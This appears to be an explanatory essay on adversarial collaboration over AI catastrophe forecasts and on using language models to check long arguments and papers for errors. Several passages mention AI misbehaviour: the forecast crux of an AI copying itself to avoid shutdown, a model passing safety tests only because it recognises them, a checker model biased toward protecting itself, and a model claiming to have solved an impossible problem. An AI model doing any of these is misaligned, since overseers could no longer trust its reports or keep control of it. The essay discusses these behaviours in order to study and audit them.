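One sceptic raised their estimate for a reason worth copying. They started at 0.000001% and noticed, during a call, that events in the next seven years had about a 50% chance of changing that number, almost certainly upwards. Someone who expects their estimate to rise should raise it now, so the sceptic multiplied it by ten. By the end it was 0.0001%, a hundred times the starting figure but still far too small to affect the group's median.

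### Value of information

Many dramatic events would make poor cruxes because they are so unlikely that nobody expects to learn anything from waiting for them. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore ranked questions by *value of information*, which is how much a person can expect the answer to shift their estimate.

In their example, Alice puts the risk of an AI catastrophe (U) at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself and avoid being shut down (C). If that happens, her estimate will go up to 28%. Her estimate if it doesn't happen follows from the other three numbers:

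(20% − 0.35 × 28%) ÷ 0.65 = 15.7%

On average, Alice expects no change at all, because a 35% chance of going up 8 points balances a 65% chance of going down 4.3. What matters is the size of the move in each case. The distance between a new estimate *p* and an old one *q* is:

D(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

| What happens by 2030 | Chance | Alice's new estimate | Distance from 20% |
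|---|---|---|---|
| An AI copies itself and avoids shutdown | 35% | 28% | 0.00797 |
| No AI does | 65% | 15.7% | 0.00267 |

The value of information is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or about 0.0045 (with logarithms to base 10). Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217 to Alice on the same scale, so her question is worth about 2% as much. The logarithms give a change from 0.1% to 0.2% more weight than percentage points would, which is reasonable because the risk doubles.

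Alice's 2% turned out to be typical of a good question. Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's best question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates. This was worth 2.4% of an oracle to the median concerned participant and nothing to the median sceptic. The sceptics' best question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would reach a risk estimate of 5%, which was worth 1.15% of an oracle to them.

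If people whose judgment you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. The participants probably meant this, and not that they would follow the crowd. Still, each side expected to learn much more from its own people than from the other side's, which is a bad sign for debate.

Six questions had no value for the median person in either group. They included two that people who argue about AI risk spend a lot of time on: whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year on average until 2030, and whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before deploying them.

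### The best shared crux

A question can inform both sides without reducing their disagreement, so the study also measured how far each answer would narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant. The best question on this measure was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. Counting its short and long versions, it was the strongest shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs.

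For this question, Rosenberg and colleagues use a sceptic and a concerned participant whom they call Blake and Yael as the typical pair.

| METR's conclusion | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Models have these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Models don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

An alarming result from METR would drive Yael and Blake further apart, because it would worry Yael and hardly affect Blake. They would move closer if METR found nothing, since Yael would then worry a little less. Blake gave the alarming result a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. With a combined probability of about 22%, the expected gap between them is 21.7 points, one point less than before.

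The published figure is slightly larger, a reduction of 1.22 points or 5.35%. The 5.35% is correct on the study's logarithmic scale, but the 1.22 points seems to come from taking 5.35% of 22.7. This error doesn't affect the conclusion that the best shared crux would close only about a twentieth of the gap.

Even that twentieth depends on who is right about METR. If Yael's 31.5% is correct, the expected gap in points doesn't shrink, for the same reason that Alice expects no change on average. If Blake's 15% is correct, the expected gap shrinks to 20.9 points.

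Small numbers like these are partly unavoidable. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that evidence will raise their estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate to 1% if METR confirmed the dangerous abilities, but gave that confirmation only a 1% chance.

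### Four explanations for the gap

The study set out to test four possible reasons for the disagreement. One was that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other or understood each other's arguments. At the end, both groups listed the best arguments on each side, and their lists mostly matched. The concerned group knew that the sceptics doubted theories without real examples and thought it would be very hard to kill every human. The sceptics knew that the concerned group saw alignment as a hard technical problem and thought competition would make companies careless.

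The match wasn't perfect. No sceptic's list included one concerned participant's argument that survival requires many things to go right. Some people also complained that the other side had misunderstood them or got facts wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues call this evidence "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer, since people can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why others find it convincing.

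The groups also expected different things to happen by 2030. The concerned gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing, while the sceptics gave 10%. But no single event on the list would have brought their estimates for 2100 much closer together. Nobody asked how they would react if several surprising events happened at once. This could matter a great deal, because events such as an AI writing better AI and an AI evading shutdown would tend to come together.

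The third explanation had more support. The groups disagreed about the longer term, though both expected powerful AI to arrive. Sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work, and concerned participants gave 88%. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics thought that a few essential tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that society might decide not to deploy the most powerful systems.

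The groups disagreed much less when the question covered a thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in human wellbeing.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned, median | Sceptics, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

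The survey changed the outcome as well as the period, so this result doesn't show that the groups agree about the danger and disagree only about the date. Before 2100, the concerned group's final estimate for existential catastrophe was more than 160 times the sceptics', while its estimate for the wider set of outcomes was about five times theirs. Much of the agreement therefore comes from counting disasters that people would survive. On the narrower question of whether AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, the median was 12% for the concerned group and 0.02% for the sceptics.

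Many of the sceptics were concerned about AI. One said a 1% risk is high, and another thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity.

### Trust in arguments with many steps

The last explanation was that the groups disagree about more than AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned from what has happened to many large animals since humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for predicting the future.

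A participant whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Teshi traced the difference to the same choice that had divided Carlsmith and Soares. On this account, sceptics multiply the probabilities of everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned multiply the probabilities of everything that must go right for it to survive. Several sceptics gave the number of steps to extinction as their main reason for thinking it unlikely, so they weren't avoiding arguments with many steps.

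When the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected to describing this as a difference in worldview. The concerned participants would be consistent, even if wrong, if they trusted long theoretical arguments on every subject, but if they trusted them only about AI, they might be making an exception for an idea they were attached to. The study can't distinguish these possibilities because participants were asked only about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues list this as a question they would like to study next.

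Another commenter thought the difference might come from the positions rather than the people. Nobody has ever built a machine that could wipe out humanity, so a sceptic can simply point to the historical record. Anyone who predicts a break with that record has to explain why the future will be different, which takes several steps no matter who is arguing.

A third commenter accepted this but denied that it helped, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when no shorter ones are available. In the commenter's view, if such an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough to be an exception. The commenter also thought that people concerned about AI risk had more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history.

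That reply is a fair warning to the concerned, but its strength depends on whether skill at forecasting short-term questions carries over to this one. Forecasters have shown their skill mostly on political events up to two years ahead, where they could learn from the results. The objection about precedent also has a weakness of its own, since always siding with the historical record would have meant missing important new technologies.

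### What the forecasts for 2025 showed

By 2025 some of the tournament's short-run questions had answers, and the institute compared the forecasts with them. AI had improved faster than either the superforecasters or the experts expected. For the results AI achieved on three tests of ability, the superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, and the experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. The superforecasters had expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts had expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

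The three tests aren't independent, because a general speed-up in AI raises the scores on all of them. So multiplying each group's probabilities and dividing one product by the other, which gives odds of about 17 to 1 in the experts' favour, overstates the evidence. If the tests amount to only one observation, the odds are between about 2 and 3.5 to 1. A reader who had trusted both groups equally about the speed of AI should now be around 70% to 80% confident in the experts' view.

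The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that the institute could check, so the experts' better results on AI may not reflect special skill. People who always expect fast progress will score well whenever progress is fast.

How much the results should change a low estimate for 2100 depends on the reasons for it. They somewhat weaken the view that AI won't matter much until 2450, because the same expectation of slow progress has already failed once. They barely affect the view that an AI would have no reason to kill people, or that some people would survive any attack, since test scores don't bear on either point. The results also don't confirm the concerned side's estimates of catastrophe, because both sides expected powerful AI this century and disagreed mainly about what would follow.

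In the 2023 study, both groups thought AI was unlikely to solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, with medians of 10% for the concerned and 20% for the sceptics. Both forecasts look too low now that Levent Alpöge has proved the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, with the help of Anthropic's AI, Claude. But neither group expected such a success to change its estimate of catastrophe much. The median sceptic would have stayed at about 0.1%, and the median concerned participant would have been at 20% after a success and about 24% without one.

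### How far to trust these numbers

The 2023 study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, and most of its questions could have ranked differently with another 22. Participants' estimates of what they would think if an event happened were also unstable. One question asked about two separate events in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned participants' median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe, if this happened, was 37%. On a later version of the question, after about an hour's thought, it was 17%.

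People may also be poor judges of what will change their minds. The concerned mostly said that new AI policies would have little effect on their estimates, but several then lowered their estimates because politicians had started to take the risk seriously. If their predictions about themselves were wrong within two months, their predictions for 2030 deserve some doubt too. The true effect of a crux might be much larger or smaller than the calculated 5%.

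Each question in the study also covered a single event. The institute's Conditional Trees project uses forecasts from AI experts to arrange such events in branches, so that the probability of each depends on the ones before it. A reader could see how someone's estimate would change after two or three surprises in a row, which a list of separate questions can't show. The 2023 study also drew on cruxes that experts had suggested for Conditional Trees.

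Researchers have started to use AI in adversarial collaboration. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes its use in a dispute among psychologists. In that dispute, as in the one about Linda, opponents can test their claims with experiments. AI might make a good test easier to find, but there may be no such test for the risk in 2100.

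### Finding the disagreement without ending it

Adversarial collaboration has a poor record of producing agreement. Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed after three experiments, only about a third of the surveyed researchers reported a clear change of belief, and the two AI groups' median estimates were more than a hundredfold apart after eight weeks. None of the projects counted errors, so they can't show whether opponents find more flaws in an argument than an ordinary critic would.

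The method is much better at showing what a disagreement depends on. The 2023 study found that the sceptics already believed powerful AI will arrive this century, so arguing for that would not have won them over. They needed reasons to think that such systems would have goals incompatible with human survival, and that people would fail to stop them.

Adversarial collaboration can also expose a gap that both sides have overlooked. People often argue about whether AI will cause explosive economic growth, as if the answer would show how dangerous AI is. Participants in the study said how they would judge the risk of catastrophe if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten said the risk would be higher, eight said lower and four said the same. Some took such growth as a sign that AI had become dangerously powerful, and others as a sign that people had learned to control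 it. Even the concerned were split, with five expecting more risk and six expecting less. An author who argues from rapid growth to either catastrophe or safety must therefore defend a step that many of their own allies would reject.

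## Using language models to check long arguments

The sceptics in the 2023 study spent weeks on the other side's arguments. A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can read a fifty-page argument in minutes and reread it as often as someone asks.

A careful check takes several requests. The user first asks the model to list the essay's claims and quote the source passage for each, so that a person can see whether the model has changed the wording. For each inference, the user gives the model only the stated premises and asks whether the next claim follows, because a model given the whole essay might fill a gap with something from another page. The user then asks for a counterexample, a case in which the premises are true and the claim is false. The user repeats these steps in fresh conversations, preferably with models from different companies, and a person judges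 whatever the models flag.

Suppose a company writes, "Our model passed every safety test, so it won't misuse its access. Staff can therefore let it run the payroll." The first inference fails if the model behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested. The second inference is reasonable if the first holds, so someone who judges the passage as a whole may accept it.

### ARES

You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, designed a method to stop an early error from excusing later ones. They call it ARES. It separates base claims, which the user supplies, from derived claims, which are supposed to follow. It also needs a language model that can estimate how probable it is that a set of premises supports a claim. It then works like this:

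1. Put each base claim in the set of accepted premises, with whatever probability the user has given it (often 100%).
2. Ask the model how probable it is that the accepted premises support the next derived claim.
3. Add that claim to the set with the same probability, as if by tossing a weighted coin.
4. Continue to the end of the argument, repeat the whole run many times, and average the probabilities for each derived claim.

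In the payroll example, the base claim is that the model passed the tests. Say this gives "it won't misuse its access" a probability of 20%. If that claim is in the set, "staff can let it run the payroll" gets 95%, and otherwise it gets 10%. Its score is:

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 10% = 27%

A checker who took the earlier step for granted would have given the later step 95%. The 27% already includes the doubt about the earlier step, so multiplying the scores of successive steps would count that doubt twice.

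The number of runs needed is ln(2*m*/δ) ÷ 2ε², where *m* is the number of derived claims, ε is the largest acceptable error in a score, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. For ten derived claims, 265 runs give a 90% chance that every score is within 0.1 of what endless runs would produce. The "guarantee" in the paper's title covers only this random variation between runs. If the language model wrongly treats passing tests as proof of safety, more runs will not correct the mistake.

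You et al. measured accuracy with a version of F1, which combines precision (the share of a checker's flags that are right) and recall (the share of the errors that it flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

*SciCoQA* (2026) tested whether models could find mismatches between scientific papers and their code. GPT-5 had a precision of 88.0% and a recall of 51.2%, for an F1 of 64.7%. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. If 5% of an argument's steps are faulty, a checker that flags every step has perfect recall but an F1 under 10%.

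Each ARES score is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding sound steps and one for finding unsound steps. Giving every step the same verdict would score about 33% when half the steps are sound. The table compares ARES, using GPT-4o-mini, with asking the same model to judge all the steps at once.

| Benchmark | ARES | All steps at once |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning (PRMBench) | 64.0% | 64.3% |
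| Long reasoning by AI models (DeltaBench) | 70.8% | 38.1% |
| Synthetic logic chains (ClaimTrees) | 90.3% | 62.8% |
| Recipes (CaptainCookRecipes) | 63.3% | 53.0% |

ARES averages 72.1% on the four benchmarks, but only 66% without the synthetic chains. You et al. built those chains from rules such as "from H3, derive AZ", then removed one rule so every later step lacked support. ARES stayed at 89% or above on chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to 30–40%.

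Essays about AI are much less tidy, and their writers rarely claim that one sentence strictly implies the next, so ARES could give low scores to reasonable steps. Someone must also split the essay into claims first, and ARES doesn't check the base claims, which are often what people disagree about. Its results also depend heavily on the model that judges support. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the average fell to 59%.

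### How many errors newer models find

GPT-4o-mini is now very old, and the best recent tests use scientific papers. Litvak planted errors in psychology papers, and Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, did the same in eight other fields. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, includes a test of 11 models on 200 papers with 717 known issues.

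| Test | Best system | Share of errors it found | Several systems pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | GPT-5.5 | 71% | 93% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | OpenAIReview, using GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 83.3% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | Skepthical | 70.6% | – |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | – |
| *K2-Horizon* | GPT-6 Astra | 77.4% | 90.0% |

The *British Medical Journal*'s reviewers found less than a third of the errors planted in the papers they were given. Those papers and errors were different, so the comparison is rough, but a good model probably now catches more errors than a typical volunteer reviewer.

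When a model finds no errors in a text, that is only weak evidence that there are none. GPT-6 Astra found every known issue in only 92 of the 200 papers, and all 11 models missed the same 72 issues. Running the same model again may not help. Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times and found no additional errors, but adding different models helped a lot.

How people set up the check matters almost as much as which model they use. Nguyen's team tested a system that reads one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of the definitions and claims so far. It found 68.4% of the faulty reasoning, compared with 36.8% for a single request about the whole paper. Zubeldia and colleagues tested Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs and download papers. It found 29% of the astrophysics errors when they simply asked for a referee report, and 61% when they gave it long, detailed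 instructions.

Even then, Claude Code never looked up a cited paper. Skepthical, which Zubeldia's team built, has to fetch the cited papers, and it found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while Claude Code found 27%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, probably because the models already knew that literature. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found a similar weakness in law. Models nearly always noticed a citation to the wrong case, but they caught only 37% to 61% of the bad citations in the hardest examples from court opinions. They often accepted a passage because it was on the right topic.

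In the *K2-Horizon* test, the average model found 50% of the issues in formal results but 35% of the overclaims in the prose, where a paper's text goes further than its mathematics supports. The figure for overclaims may be the most relevant one for essays about AI.

### False alarms

One measure of false alarms is the share of flags that are wrong. Zubeldia's team found that this share was below 10% for most systems on papers without planted errors. GPT-5.5, the best at finding errors in machine learning papers, was wrong in 9 of its 69 flags there. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable than general ones. In machine learning papers, 67% of the mathematical flags from the leading systems were false.

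These rates may be too low because other AI models did much of the judging, and the only human check covered one paper and didn't include false alarms. People who used Nguyen's system on papers they chose disliked about 41% of the comments they voted on, mostly for being wrong or trivial.

The other measure, the share of sound material that a checker flags, can distinguish checkers that look equally good on recall alone. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), which paired flawed problems with valid ones, gives an extreme case. On one kind of problem, GPT-6-Luna rejected all 20 flawed versions but also flagged 18 of the 20 valid ones. On another kind, Gemini 4 Argon rejected all 18 flawed versions and solved all 18 valid ones.

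When faults are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can make most of a model's objections wrong, as with human critics, so a person has to judge each objection by its reasons. A model's reasoning can also contradict its verdict. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that a model can identify a problem as impossible and still present it as solved.

### Judging objections without an answer key

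There is no list of the errors in a real argument such as Carlsmith's report. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, worked around this by rating objections instead of conclusions. Two people who disagree about whether AI will be catastrophic may still agree that a particular objection fails.

They collected 951 critiques of texts on subjects including AI safety, ethics and decision theory, and rated how strong, central, correct and clear each critique was. For a sample of 52 critiques, several experts compared their ratings and discussed the differences for seven or eight hours. Only three large disagreements remained. Most of the initial disagreements had arisen because the experts read the text differently or had different views on how much detail an objection needs.

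One text in the collection is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. Its argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique of this argument is that the first premise already contains an "ought", which is mistaken because that premise only describes what she believes. The moral claim is hidden in the second premise, which implies that all her moral beliefs are true. Three experts rated the critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9 and produced a fluent explanation that called it excellent.

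GPT-5 did best among the models that Cooper and colleagues tested. Its ratings differed from Cooper's by about 0.21 on average, while Oesterheld's differed by 0.14. Newer models may have closed that gap. Extra "thinking" time made little difference. The researchers suspect this is because companies train models' thinking mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

### Mapping the AI risk debate from podcasts

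Models can also lay out what people have argued, which is easier than judging it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) uses them to map the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews that often cover AI. A revised version from September 2026 covers nearly all of the first 493 episodes. Two models separately summarised each guest's views and extracted the conclusions and premises, and a third model combined their outputs.

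This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, typically with about five premises each. For 76% of the conclusions, the argument relied on at least one premise the guest never stated. Guests seldom left facts unstated, but they left about 40% of their definitions and value judgments implicit. A list of these unstated premises would be a good place to look for hidden errors, although a model can also invent a premise the speaker would reject.

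The models then compared optimists with pessimists. For the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, they traced seven conflicts to three basic questions:

- Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- Can well-behaved AI systems stop rogue ones?
- Does the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technology apply to a disaster that allows no second chance?

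Across all the opposing pairs on existential risk, about 40% of the basic disagreements concerned causes, 26% forecasts, and only 11% values.

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning. They accepted 196 without reservation and found nothing invented. But they compared the chains with the models' summaries, not with the interviews, so they could have missed a mistake in a summary. They had also reviewed an earlier version's output for the same 30 summaries, and the researchers had been refining their instructions to the models, so the result may be better than it would be on new interviews. For the comparison between optimists and pessimists, Koçak and colleagues mainly report how often the models agreed with one another. They did not try to judge whether anyone's premises were true or reasoning was sound, so the map can show where LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree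 but not which of them is right.

### Persuasive objections and agreeable models

A model's objection can be convincing but wrong. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the comparisons that were not ties. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage.

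The researchers assigned the sides at random, so GPT-4 can't have won by choosing the better-supported side. Its text also scored higher than people's on a measure of logical and analytical language. Prose that sounds carefully reasoned is therefore poor evidence that an objection is valid. As a precaution, the user can ask a second model for the best defence of each flagged step. If the defence is as convincing as the objection, the user needs another reason to choose between them, such as a counterexample.

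Training a model to please its users can also make it too ready to agree with them. Cooper and colleagues worried that this would make newer models worse judges, and that safety training might discourage models from questioning widely accepted ideas. In their tests, models that were more capable overall still tended to judge critiques better. Users can reduce the problem by not telling the model who wrote the argument or giving their own opinion of it. They can also submit two arguments with the same gap but opposite conclusions, such as one that infers catastrophe from rapid economic growth and another that infers safety. If the model objects to only one, the conclusion is probably affecting its judgment.

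Shared assumptions are harder to remove. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, including the essays they may later have to check, so they can all miss a possibility that few people have written about. In theory, checking each step separately can also miss an error, because a long argument might be wrong even though nobody can show that any single step is wrong.

### When the argument is about AI

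Suppose a language model is checking an argument that today's models hide their aims from people. If the argument is wrong, the checker is presumably honest and might reject it 80% of the time. If the argument is right, the checker may have a reason to protect itself and might reject it 95% of the time. With these invented numbers, a rejection is slightly more likely if the argument is right, so it shouldn't reassure anyone that the argument is wrong.

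Most arguments about AI risk are about future systems and could be right even if every current model is honest. The company that trained the model checking such an argument still has an interest in the conclusion. Training could make the model too quick to dismiss the danger or, if the company's staff worry about AI, too quick to accept that the danger is real.

People can avoid much of this problem by using only objections they can verify. If a model points out that "power" means different things in two premises, a reader can confirm it without trusting the model. Software such as Lean can check any part of the argument that someone has turned into formal mathematics.

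A bigger danger is that a model fails to flag a flaw, because a person who reads only the flagged steps won't see it. To guard against this, people can also read a random sample of the other steps. Suppose a model flags 30 of an argument's 200 steps, and experts check a random 20 of the remaining 170 without using AI. If they find two flaws, there are probably around 17 among the 170, though such a small sample gives only a rough estimate.

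Outsiders could also plant matching flaws in alarming and reassuring arguments and compare how many a model finds in each kind. The flaws would have to look ordinary, because a model that recognised the test might be more careful than usual. Using models from several developers would help, especially ones that outsiders can run on their own computers. A company that wants its own model to review its risk report could let outsiders plant the flaws and choose which of the steps the model didn't flag the experts should read.
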